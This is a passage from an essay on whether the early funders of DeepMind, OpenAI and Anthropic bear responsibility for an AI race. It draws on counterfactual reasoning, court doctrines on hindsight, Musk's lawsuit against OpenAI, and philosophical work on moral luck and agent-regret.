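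The early funding also helped draw in Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Bill Gates and Satya Nadella a long email headed "thoughts on OpenAI", which Fortune (2024) describes as the start of the company's investment in AI. Scott feared that Microsoft was falling far behind. He was struck by the ambition of DeepMind and Google Brain as well as OpenAI, so Microsoft might have been worried even if OpenAI hadn't existed, though it would have had no lab as convenient to fund.

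The link from OpenAI to Anthropic is much firmer. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI's leadership, as KTVU's *Live updates* notes. OpenAI's donors had paid some of their salaries, including $384,167 to Dario Amodei as research director in 2018. OpenAI also gave them the chance to work on very large models. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Amodei pressed to use all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver for a new language model, while many colleagues doubted it would work.

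Even so, OpenAI's donors did not cause the split. According to a summary of the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei has said he left because of distrust and dishonesty at OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders had got on better, the same donations might have produced one lab instead of two. If OpenAI had never existed, some of these researchers would presumably have worked at Google and might have left to start a company.

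OpenAI also led to a fourth lab, xAI, which Musk founded after being OpenAI's largest early donor. The judge in his lawsuit called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the field he said could kill everyone.

A funder's likely effect shrinks with every link in the causal chain. Suppose there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would have failed without its first investors, a 60% chance that OpenAI would not have started without DeepMind, and an 80% chance that Anthropic would not have started without OpenAI. The chance that Anthropic would not exist without DeepMind's first investors is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. These figures are invented, but unless a critic is nearly certain of every link, Thiel's responsibility for Anthropic is much weaker than his responsibility for DeepMind.

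There might also have been a race without any of these labs. When Microsoft invested, OpenAI listed a major AI advance for every year since 2012, which was three years before OpenAI launched. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues a news story about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. However, henryaj doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models, and thinks American labs may have provoked the Chinese competition they said they needed to stay ahead of. ChatGPT cannot have caused the Chinese plan, which came out more than five years earlier. But the plan does not show that China would have moved as fast, or built the same kind of AI, without an American example.

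### Where things stood in December 2026

The three labs that the early funders backed now lead the field. In a November 2026 ranking of AI models by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

Many of the people involved want to go more slowly. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed making risk assessments compulsory and letting the government block dangerous training, though he opposed a general pause.

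In August David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. The journalist Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Hassabis proposed a milder scheme, in which an American regulator would vet models that labs chose to submit. henryaj thought this was far too weak and far too late.

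Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The evaluation group METR was somewhat more reassuring in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one.

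The labs have also produced benefits. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to TechSpot. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents wrote in 11 days, and in November OpenAI released AI solutions to two famous problems in optimisation. The labs' safety research has produced findings that others can use. In October, for example, Anthropic's researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Altman testified that OpenAI's nonprofit now funds research on Alzheimer's disease and on protecting people as AI advances.

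So far the funders' money has helped build products that people want and helped create a competition that many of the competitors say is moving too fast. The catastrophe that critics fear has not happened, and most of the benefits that the labs promise have not arrived yet.

### One set of donations, four verdicts

A person who judges only by results would have had to keep changing their mind about OpenAI's first donors:

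| Year | What an observer could see | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A small nonprofit that gave its research away | Generous, perhaps naive |
| 2020 | A company tied to Microsoft, with no mass-market product | The donors' charity had turned into a business |
| 2023 | ChatGPT, a race with Google and a failed attempt to remove Altman | The donors had helped start something dangerous |
| 2026 | Huge use and scientific results, but labs that want to slow down | Disputed |

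In 2016 OpenAI told the tax authorities that it would regularly release its results and share its software under open licences, according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI spent $11.2 million that year. A critic could have called the project reckless, as Scott Alexander nearly did, but could not have pointed to any harm it had done.

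The mood had changed by the time Microsoft invested. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described how OpenAI had "got into bed with Microsoft". Donations to the nonprofit fell from $49.9 million in 2018 to $2.7 million in 2020. The obvious complaint then was that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk had a different complaint. In December 2018, he still gave OpenAI no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change.

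In 2023, a judgment of Open Philanthropy's grant could go out of date within days. On 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Altman, a participant in a forum discussion of the grant wrote that it still seemed like a good bet "as of 5:36pm PST", but worried that Altman might return and remove the directors who cared most about safety. Altman returned within the week.

Even the financial result of the early donations has changed greatly. OpenAI's nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024. In May 2026 Altman defended creating a for-profit by saying he could never have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy, referring to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company. If the stake is worth that much, it is about 1,500 times the $133 million that donors gave. Someone who cares only about the charity's wealth should now rank those gifts among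 the most successful ever made, but a person concerned about AI safety may draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure, because it measures how much money depends on OpenAI continuing to grow.

The 2026 verdict could also change. If the labs agree to slow down and the agreement holds, people may decide it was lucky that the labs' leaders had worried about AI from the beginning. If one of the unreleased models causes a disaster, the early funders will look far worse, although they will have done nothing new.

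### Better or worse than what?

People who agree that the early funders had a large effect can still disagree about whether it was good or bad. Researchers call this uncertainty about the sign (plus or minus) of an effect, which is different from uncertainty about its size. A donor to a soup kitchen, for example, may wonder how many people the money fed, but does not normally worry that it made hunger worse.

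Suppose a funder thinks a lab has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. Swapping the two chances makes it −10. This small change in the estimate turns a good investment into a bad one, while giving twice as much money only doubles the possible good and harm.

Tallinn says that when his fund decides on grants, the question of whether the effect will be good or bad comes up repeatedly. He thinks venture capitalists find this uncertainty hard to accept because outside AI they almost never meet a start-up that might do more harm than good. He recalls an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives talked about wanting to create lots of "externalities", economists' term for side effects on other people, as though side effects could only be good.

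Any donor who paid for research on reinforcement learning from human feedback supported both AI safety and the AI race. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped to invent it as a way of making AI do what people want. It also turned language models into helpful assistants that companies could sell, and henryaj counts it among the things that were essential to building the technology its inventors feared.

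The same difficulty affected the debate about Open Philanthropy's grant. Greenblatt argued that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be well worth making the race 0.001% faster, though he thought the true speed-up was much larger. Nick Laing replied that his instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra 5% of focus would do good, but that a decent counterargument could change his mind. They could have agreed on every fact about the grant and still disagreed about whether it did more good than harm, because neither knew how much a month of extra preparation is worth compared with a somewhat more careful lab.

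The answer also depends on what would have happened without the funding. OpenAI's donors may have done serious harm if nobody would otherwise have built powerful AI for another 20 years, but some good if Google would have led alone, with founders as unconcerned as Musk says Page was. But a company with no close rival might also have taken more time over safety, as Benjamin Hoffman argued in 2017. Nobody can observe these alternatives. Tallinn has tried to imagine the world in which he turned Anthropic down, and says he does not find it obviously better, though he adds that the difference may not be visible yet.

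## How do courts treat hindsight when they judge donors and investors?

Courts nearly always judge decisions that have gone wrong. Beneficiaries do not sue a trustee who doubled their money, and a driver who glances at a phone and hits nobody rarely ends up in court. Judges worried about hindsight bias long before psychologists studied it, and they developed rules for assessing a decision by what the person who made it could have known at the time.

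Critics who think the early funders wrongly started an AI race would struggle to sue them for it. A shareholder normally loses no more than the money invested, whatever the company does, and a donor is rarely liable for what a charity does with a gift. But courts have long experience of judging decisions after the outcome is known, and their rules are evidence of how to do this fairly. The rules do not settle who deserves moral blame. Courts also have to compensate victims, end disputes and give people standards they can follow, so they sometimes let off people who behaved badly.

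### How much care is enough?

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In January 1944 a tug crew was moving barges in New York harbour when several broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted away and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault because nobody was on board.

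Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* quotes Hand's rule that "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P". B is the burden of a precaution, L is the loss an accident would cause, and P is the probability of that accident.

Suppose a barge owner can hire a watchman for the winter for $2,000. The watchman would prevent an accident that has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $100,000 in damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, so an owner who doesn't hire the watchman is careless, even if nothing happens that winter. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $1,000, and the owner is not negligent for going without a watchman, even if the barge sinks.

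The sinking plays no part in this calculation. Hand decided against the owner because of things anyone could have known before the sinking. The January days were short, wartime traffic was heavy, and crews were constantly moving barges, so it was reasonable to expect some of them to work hastily.

The sinking does affect what the owner has to pay. If two owners take the same 5% risk by going without a watchman, they are equally careless, but the one whose barge sinks may owe $100,000 while the other owes nothing. Courts accept this resultant luck because somebody has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to put it on a careless owner than on the owner of the flour.

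For the funder of an AGI lab, the burden could be the cost of studying how rivals would react. Suppose a $100,000 study would lower the chance of a harmful race by one percentage point, and the race would cause $1 billion in damage. The study would prevent an expected $10 million of that damage, so a funder who skips it is careless whether or not a race follows.

The formula is much less help in deciding whether to fund the lab at all. If someone thinks a race could end in human extinction, the potential loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution. The same reasoning could equally justify refusing to fund a new lab or funding one to challenge a company whose leaders seem dangerous, which was Musk's reason for backing OpenAI. Hand himself wrote in 1949 that the cost of care was the only one of the three quantities that could ever be expressed in figures, and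 that often even it could not.

### One fire, two verdicts

A fire in Sydney Harbour shows how much a finding of foreseeability can depend on the evidence. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil spread to a nearby dock where men were welding, caught fire and did serious damage.

The dock's owners sued the company that had chartered the ship. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that this kind of oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for such appeals, ruled against the owners, holding that a careless person is liable only for the kind of damage that was foreseeable.

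The owners of two ships damaged at the dock also sued, and in 1966 the same court ruled for them. It found, on the evidence in their case, that the ship's engineer should have known of a small but real risk of fire. The dock's owners had good reason not to press that argument when they sued, because their own men were doing the welding and would have looked careless too.

The people who know most about the early funding of AI labs have reasons to leave things out. Thiel has had no court fight over DeepMind like Musk's over OpenAI, and outsiders who conclude that Thiel could not have foreseen an AI race might change their minds if they knew more about what he was told.

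The judges in 1966 also rejected the idea that people may ignore a risk simply because it is small. They thought a reasonable person would ignore a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Keeping the oil out of the harbour would have cost the company nothing. By that standard, an investor in 2011 who put the chance of funding a race at one in 500 could not dismiss the risk merely because it was small. He might still have been right to invest if refusing would have meant giving up something valuable and no cheap safeguard was available.

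### Trustees and directors

Negligence law mostly protects strangers. Courts use more lenient rules when people complain about how somebody managed their money.

In 1830 Harvard College and a Boston hospital asked the highest court of Massachusetts to make a trustee, Francis Amory, pay for losses on money they were due to inherit. He had invested it in company shares, which had fallen. The court refused. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," the judge said, pointing out that safer-looking investments could fail too.

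The modern version is the prudent investor rule. Nearly every American state has adopted some form of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. It directs courts to assess a trustee's decision by the facts and circumstances at the time, "and not by hindsight". Trustees must make a reasonable effort to check the facts, and courts consider each investment as part of the whole portfolio. A trustee could sensibly have put 1% of a large fund into a company like DeepMind. Putting in all of a widow's savings would have been reckless, even if they had earned the 5,000% return that DeepMind's first investors made.

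American courts apply the business judgment rule to company directors. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), Delaware's supreme court described it as a presumption that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants a court to reconsider a decision usually has to disprove part of that presumption first, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally.

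After the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors over huge losses on risky mortgages. They listed public warnings that they said the directors should have noticed, much as critics now list warnings about an AI race. The Delaware judge, William Chandler, dismissed most of the case in 2009. He thought it almost impossible for a court to tell in hindsight whether directors had assessed a business risk properly.

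Directors can still lose if they decided carelessly, even if the result was good. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk about the deal and not read the agreement. The price was $55 a share, nearly 50% more than the market price. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court nevertheless found them grossly negligent, because they had not learned what the company was worth.

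Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would do fairly well by these standards, because the foundation sought advice and recorded its reasons. But a court reviewing a similar decision by company directors would ask whether people without Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI had approved it.

Courts are lenient with company directors for reasons that don't apply well to risks that fall on the public. Ralph Winter, a federal judge, set out these reasons in *Joy v. North* in 1982. He doubted that courts could reconstruct a business decision years later, and this is equally true of funders' decisions. He also argued that shareholders benefit when directors take chances, and can protect themselves by spreading their money over many companies. People who never bought shares in an AI lab did not choose the risk of an AI race, and they cannot protect themselves by diversifying. So a critic can reasonably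 be lenient about whether a funder wasted money and still apply the stricter test of negligence to the danger the funder created for everyone else.

### Do jurors and judges manage it?

In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether people could apply Hand's kind of reasoning after an accident. In their scenario, debris caught under a city's drawbridge in winter could make the river flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator to raise the bridge. Participants learned that the expense was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%.

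One group decided, in an imaginary hearing held before any flood, whether the city should hire the operator. Only 24% said it should. Another group acted as jurors in a trial after a flood had damaged a riverside property. Apart from the flood, they had much the same evidence, but 57% found the city negligent for not hiring the operator.

Kamin and Rachlinski also gave some jurors a judge's instruction that warned them about hindsight and encouraged them to consider other ways events could have gone, but it made no detectable difference. Kneer and Skoczeń later had more success reducing hindsight bias when people read both endings of a story in full, which suggests that a brief instruction is too weak.

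In 1998 Rachlinski argued that courts had partly adapted to hindsight bias. If jurors tend to find negligence whenever harm occurs, defendants pay for accidents they had no duty to prevent. Rules that keep such decisions away from jurors, including the business judgment rule, may help more than asking jurors to ignore the outcome.

Professional judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment that Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan published in 2016. They recruited 84 German judges at training courses and gave them a criminal case. As in Fischhoff's experiments, only some, chosen at random, learned the outcome. All the judges then rated how foreseeable the harm was and decided whether the defendant had been negligent.

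Judges who knew the outcome found the harm significantly more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. In the statistical analysis, the higher foreseeability ratings appeared to explain the extra findings of negligence, as in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with ordinary people. The judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so the study provides little evidence about judges late in their careers.

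When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked judges whether some sort of harm had been foreseeable, without naming the harm, the answers of those who knew the outcome did not differ detectably from the answers of those who didn't. The researchers warn that judges who knew the outcome may have understood this vaguer question differently. But if the result holds, people looking back may be better at judging whether a funder should have expected some kind of trouble than whether the funder should have expected the race that happened.

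Studies of American judges have had mixed results. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told each one of three ways an appeal had ended. When asked which ending had been most likely beforehand, about four in five of those who had been told the appeal court upheld the ruling chose that ending, compared with fewer than half of the others. Ten years later, the same researchers asked over 900 judges whether police had had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the police had found evidence ruled much like those who did not. Detailed precedents on what counts as good grounds for a search may have protected them from hindsight bias, but there are no precedents for funding an AGI lab.

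Palo Alto University also describes a remedy for expert witnesses, in which a court gives the expert only the information that the defendant had and asks what a careful person would have done. This would fail in a famous case because the expert would recognise it. Anyone who read Musk's emails from 2015, for example, would know what happened next. The remedy might work for small investors. A reviewer could read the reports that backers of DeepMind and Vicarious relied on, with names and telltale details removed, and say which investments looked careless.

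### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking a charity he had funded and turning it into a business. He sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. His case might have led a court to examine the decisions behind OpenAI's first donations, but the trial in Oakland, California, ended on a much narrower point.

In September 2017, as OpenAI's founders argued about creating a for-profit, Musk emailed them that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was just a "fool" giving them free money for a start-up. The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that jurors saw the email on 29 April 2026. In his testimony, Musk again called himself a fool for funding OpenAI.

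In 2017 Musk was warning his co-founders about what his donations would become if they chose a for-profit. By 2026 he knew the company was hugely valuable, which made giving it money without getting any shares look much more foolish. His 2017 email is therefore a better guide than his 2026 account to what he thought while OpenAI still depended on him. The email was also awkward for his lawsuit, because it showed he had suspected his co-founders' plans almost seven years before he sued.

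The trial did not examine whether funding OpenAI had put the public in danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, she ruled out the risk of human extinction. Protesters outside the courthouse condemned both Musk and Altman, but the jury was not asked to decide on their accusation.

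The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with whether Musk had sued in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). A claim was too late if Musk had known of the conduct behind it before a cut-off date. The American Bazaar listed these dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third, which was against Microsoft.

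OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that OpenAI had openly set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the wrong was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early on this point because the facts were in dispute.

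On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims.

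The ruling is about when a donor learned of a grievance. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, and nobody asked them whether his $38 million donation was wise. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "substantive", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt is right that the jurors had to settle a real dispute about what Musk knew. But their finding is not evidence of whether Musk, or any other donor, should have foreseen an AI race in 2015.

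Hindsight can also distort judgments about what someone knew. A juror who has watched OpenAI become one of the world's most valuable companies may see the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019 as an unmistakable sign of what was coming. Its significance was less clear at the time, when OpenAI still limited investors' profits and its nonprofit was in charge. The jurors may still have been right, since they also had emails from the time, and the judge thought substantial evidence supported their finding.

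At the trial, C. Paul Wazzan, an expert for Musk, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or roughly $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Gonzalez Rogers had just heard this estimate, in a hearing on damages without the jury, when the verdict arrived. Because of the dismissal, she never had to rule on the figure.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only this announcement, although its headline implies that he had already appealed. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Musk's lawyers might try to exploit the unusual use of an advisory jury, since its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, as the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May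 Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Even a successful appeal would probably concern when a reasonable donor should have realised that OpenAI had changed, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

### Bankman-Fried's lucky investment

Sam Bankman-Fried wanted a court to take a good result into account. A jury convicted him in 2023 of defrauding his businesses' customers, investors and lenders. He had spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits on other things, and his companies had bought stakes in many start-ups, including a $500 million stake in Anthropic.

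Some of those investments did very well. By early 2024, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy expected to repay customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars when FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that customers would therefore lose nothing and asked for a sentence of about six years.

Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan called the argument about repayment misleading, logically flawed and speculative. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins, and said that such a thief does not deserve a shorter sentence for repaying his victims out of the winnings.

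Kaplan gave some weight to results. He counted more than $11 billion in losses, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger frauds. But those guidelines give credit for money returned before anyone discovers the crime, not for what victims may recover later. A rise in Anthropic's share price after FTX collapsed could not change how much Bankman-Fried had taken, or the risk he had imposed on people without their consent.

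A similar refusal to count good luck applies when judging the early funders. Anyone who thinks DeepMind's investors should not be blamed for an unforeseeable race cannot also treat their profits as proof that they chose well. The comparison goes no further, because Bankman-Fried's crime was using other people's money without permission, as the trustee in Williams's example does when he gambles with children's money. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested their own money in the same company, so Kaplan's sentence has no bearing on whether they acted wrongly.

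FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares in two deals, the first for $884 million and the second, in 2024, for about $452 million. The total of around $1.3 billion was 2.7 times what FTX had paid. American bankruptcy courts usually apply a version of the business judgment rule to such sales, and the estate's managers had good reasons to sell in 2024, even though Anthropic's value has since risen so far that the sale can look like a terrible mistake. They held a large stake in one private company with an uncertain future, and customers had been waiting over a year for their money.

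## What should follow when a defensible funding decision turns out badly?

Suppose Hugh, the investor whose lab set off a race, had good reasons to invest and asked every question a careful person would have asked. Most philosophers in the debate over moral luck would say he is not to blame. But he may still owe something, and people might reasonably expect him to feel bad, explain himself or help repair the damage. They might also stop taking his advice about which labs to fund.

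These responses have different conditions, which people arguing about the early funders often run together:

| Response | Does it require fault? | What it could mean for a funder |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Yes | Resentment or condemnation |
| Agent-regret | No, only a part in causing the harm | Distress that a bystander would not feel |
| Explanation | No | Publishing the reasons for the decision |
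| Repair | Not always | Paying for work on AI safety |
| Loss of trust | No, only evidence of poor judgment | Other people stop following the funder's lead |

A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake because of an illness has done nothing wrong, but her patients should still find somebody else.

### Williams's lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about the accident is sorry it happened, but the driver also feels what Williams called agent-regret, the regret a person feels for harm they caused, even without fault. He wishes he had not done it, and he may want to do something for the family, although he knows he cannot make up for the death. His friends will rightly tell him it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he had been too quick to say so himself.

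*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes agent-regret as distress about bad consequences for which someone is causally but not morally responsible. The obvious objection is that the driver seems confused if he reproaches himself while knowing he did nothing wrong, and that the kindest thing would be to talk him out of it.

That objection assumes that agent-regret includes a belief in one's own guilt, which is doubtful. A woman whose father dies in hospital while she is asleep at home may wish bitterly that she had been with him, without thinking she ought to have stayed awake. The driver's regret could be like hers, except that he took part in the death.

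The driver knows that his lorry hit the child, but an early funder seldom knows whether the money changed anything. A closer comparison would be several lorries driving down the same dark road on a night when one of them kills somebody and none of the drivers feels a bump. Each driver has reason to worry but cannot be sure he has anything to regret. Even so, a driver who checked his bumper would seem more decent than one who preferred not to know. The equivalent for a funder would be to try honestly to find out what the money did.

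### Wolf and the broken vase

*The Moral of Moral Luck* (Wolf, 2001) changes the example so that both truck drivers are slightly at fault. Each has put off having his brakes checked, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One kills a child who runs into the road. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident in the newspaper and immediately makes an appointment to have his brakes fixed.

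Wolf thinks the two drivers are equally to blame. But she asks us to imagine that the driver who killed the child booked the repair and went back to work untroubled, as the other driver did. We would be appalled. If the lucky driver had nightmares for weeks and felt as guilty as if he had killed a child, we would worry about his mental health. So equal blame does not seem to call for equal reactions.

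She explains this by describing a virtue she can find no name for, which is taking somewhat more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than fault requires. If you break a vase at a friend's house and it is unclear whether you were careless, you should offer to pay. Another guest who only saw it fall could offer too, but that would be generous in a slightly puzzling way. If you refused to offer because nobody had proved you careless, you might have behaved badly even if you were right about the facts.

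Wolf considers this a virtue for two reasons. It resembles generosity, because it gives other people more than justice requires. It is also a way of accepting that our actions have effects we cannot fully control. She thinks people who regard only their intentions as their own cut themselves off from everyone their actions affect.

The virtue may extend to harm done by an organisation one runs. That matters for the early funders because a foundation cannot feel regret. Whoever leads Open Philanthropy could take responsibility for explaining the OpenAI grant, even if they had no part in approving it in 2017.

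Taking more responsibility is not always better, though. An investor who announced that he personally had doomed humanity would be exaggerating his own importance. Wolf says people must offer the right amount to the right person, and she admits she has not worked out how much that is. When someone breaks a vase, its price settles the amount fairly well, but there is no comparable figure for an AI race. If Hugh gave 1% of his profits to safety research and said he had done his part, a critic could not use Wolf's account to judge whether he was being stingy. Wolf also leaves open how the virtue applies to good effects, which matters for the early funders because their labs have done good as well as harm.

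*Being Moved*, a thesis that compares Wolf's ideas with Heidegger's, makes the opposite complaint, that the virtue Wolf proposes does not go far enough. Wolf wanted to find some truth in the view that the driver who kills is more to blame, but the thesis argues that she has not done justice to that view.

### Enoch on taking responsibility

David Enoch and Marmor argued that results make nobody more blameworthy. Enoch still agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, and thinks it can be even if moral luck does not exist. His *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it.

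People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they admit it, but nobody today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, whatever they say. Enoch thinks there is an area in between, which he calls penumbral agency. It includes what our country does, what our young children do and those consequences of our actions that we could not control. We are not responsible for these things at first, but we can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes we have a duty to do so.

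On this view, the lorry driver is not responsible for the child's death, but it would be wrong for him to refuse to take any responsibility for it. He has that duty through luck, just as someone who happens to walk past a drowning child has a duty to help. Enoch sees nothing mysterious in this, because nearly all our duties depend on circumstances.

One could object that this duty itself depends on luck, since Hugh has it and Nora, whose lab faded away, does not. If Hugh ignores it, he becomes blameworthy, while Nora does not, even if she would have ignored it in his place. Enoch can accept this because it is luck in circumstances, which is harder to avoid than luck in results. Hugh can also control whether he does his duty now in a way that he could never control the race.

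It is also puzzling how a decision made today could make someone responsible for something that happened years ago. Enoch argues that the idea is coherent, but funders may not need it. *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) discusses how people can take responsibility for events that somebody else caused, and distinguishes between accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. This account fits funders well, because the labs did the racing. A funder who made a reasonable decision could take on and fulfil an obligation to reduce the danger without pretending to have been at fault.

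It is harder to say how far such obligations extend. If the lab Hugh funded rushes out an unsafe product, that is closely connected to his decision to invest. A rival's reaction is less closely connected, and a lab that the rival's former employees start five years later is even less so. Thiel might owe the public an explanation about DeepMind without owing one about Anthropic.

### Tallinn after "Plan A failed"

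Tallinn was disappointed with companies he had helped to fund when he told Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Anthropic and other labs he had invested in did not sign. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between worrying in private and avoiding any public step that would help. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions.

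By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train AI models, and he said he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

Few investors talk so frankly about a company they partly own. But Tallinn was not admitting fault. A plan can fail without having been a mistake, and he has since defended the investment. He also said little about his own errors, because his complaint was mainly about how the labs had behaved. In a fuller account, he would explain why he had expected the labs to act on their private worries when they might lose their place in the race by doing so.

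Tallinn came closer to this in April 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He said that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race. He recalled that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer. Tallinn said this plan stopped working once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others. He had led Anthropic's first funding round, but he did not mention his own part in that answer.

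Benjamin Hoffman warned in 2017 that a credible competitor would take away DeepMind's freedom to stop. Tallinn usually defends his investment in Anthropic by saying that venture capitalists would have funded it anyway. That explains why he thought his investment would do little harm, but not why he thought it would give him much influence.

His investment seems to have given him little influence. He told Hsu that each stakeholder had less say as Anthropic grew. Later in the episode he told another interviewer that he did not think he could make any of the companies act against their wishes. He had turned down a board seat because it would conflict with his work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute. He claimed no direct part in Anthropic's decision that spring to hold back its powerful Mythos model, but he welcomed it as the first serious sign that a lab might restrain itself. The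 decision is some evidence for his original hope that a careful lab would behave differently.

He has changed what he does outside the labs. When he began, he supported a few small research groups and tried to get universities interested. Later he and his colleagues spoke to legislators, but he said they had made little progress with the current American administration. He was now trying to build so much public demand for rules that politicians would have to respond.

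Hsu also asked whether he lost sleep over AI. Tallinn said he did not, because he worries about it in his conscious reasoning but feels calm intuitively. Some of his friends want him to train himself to feel more alarmed because it would make him more effective, and he thinks they are probably right. He was talking about the danger in general, and nobody had asked whether he felt bad about his own part in it. Wolf might find such calm disturbing in someone who believed he had helped cause the danger. But few people can feel about a slow, shared and uncertain harm what the lorry driver feels about running over a child. If Tallinn acts as a person with agent-regret would, the public gains little if he loses sleep as well.

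Musk has also expressed regret, calling himself a fool for funding OpenAI, but he was complaining that other people had taken advantage of him, whereas agent-regret is about harm one has done to others.

The right kind of regret could require different things from different funders. Tallinn has been candid about his reasons, so what he has left to explain is mostly what he got wrong. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the OpenAI grant in 2017, but has not published the reviews it planned to do. Publishing them now, with anything confidential to OpenAI's board removed, would help outsiders more than an apology would. DeepMind's other early investors could start by saying what they believed in 2011 and whether they still have any documents that show it.

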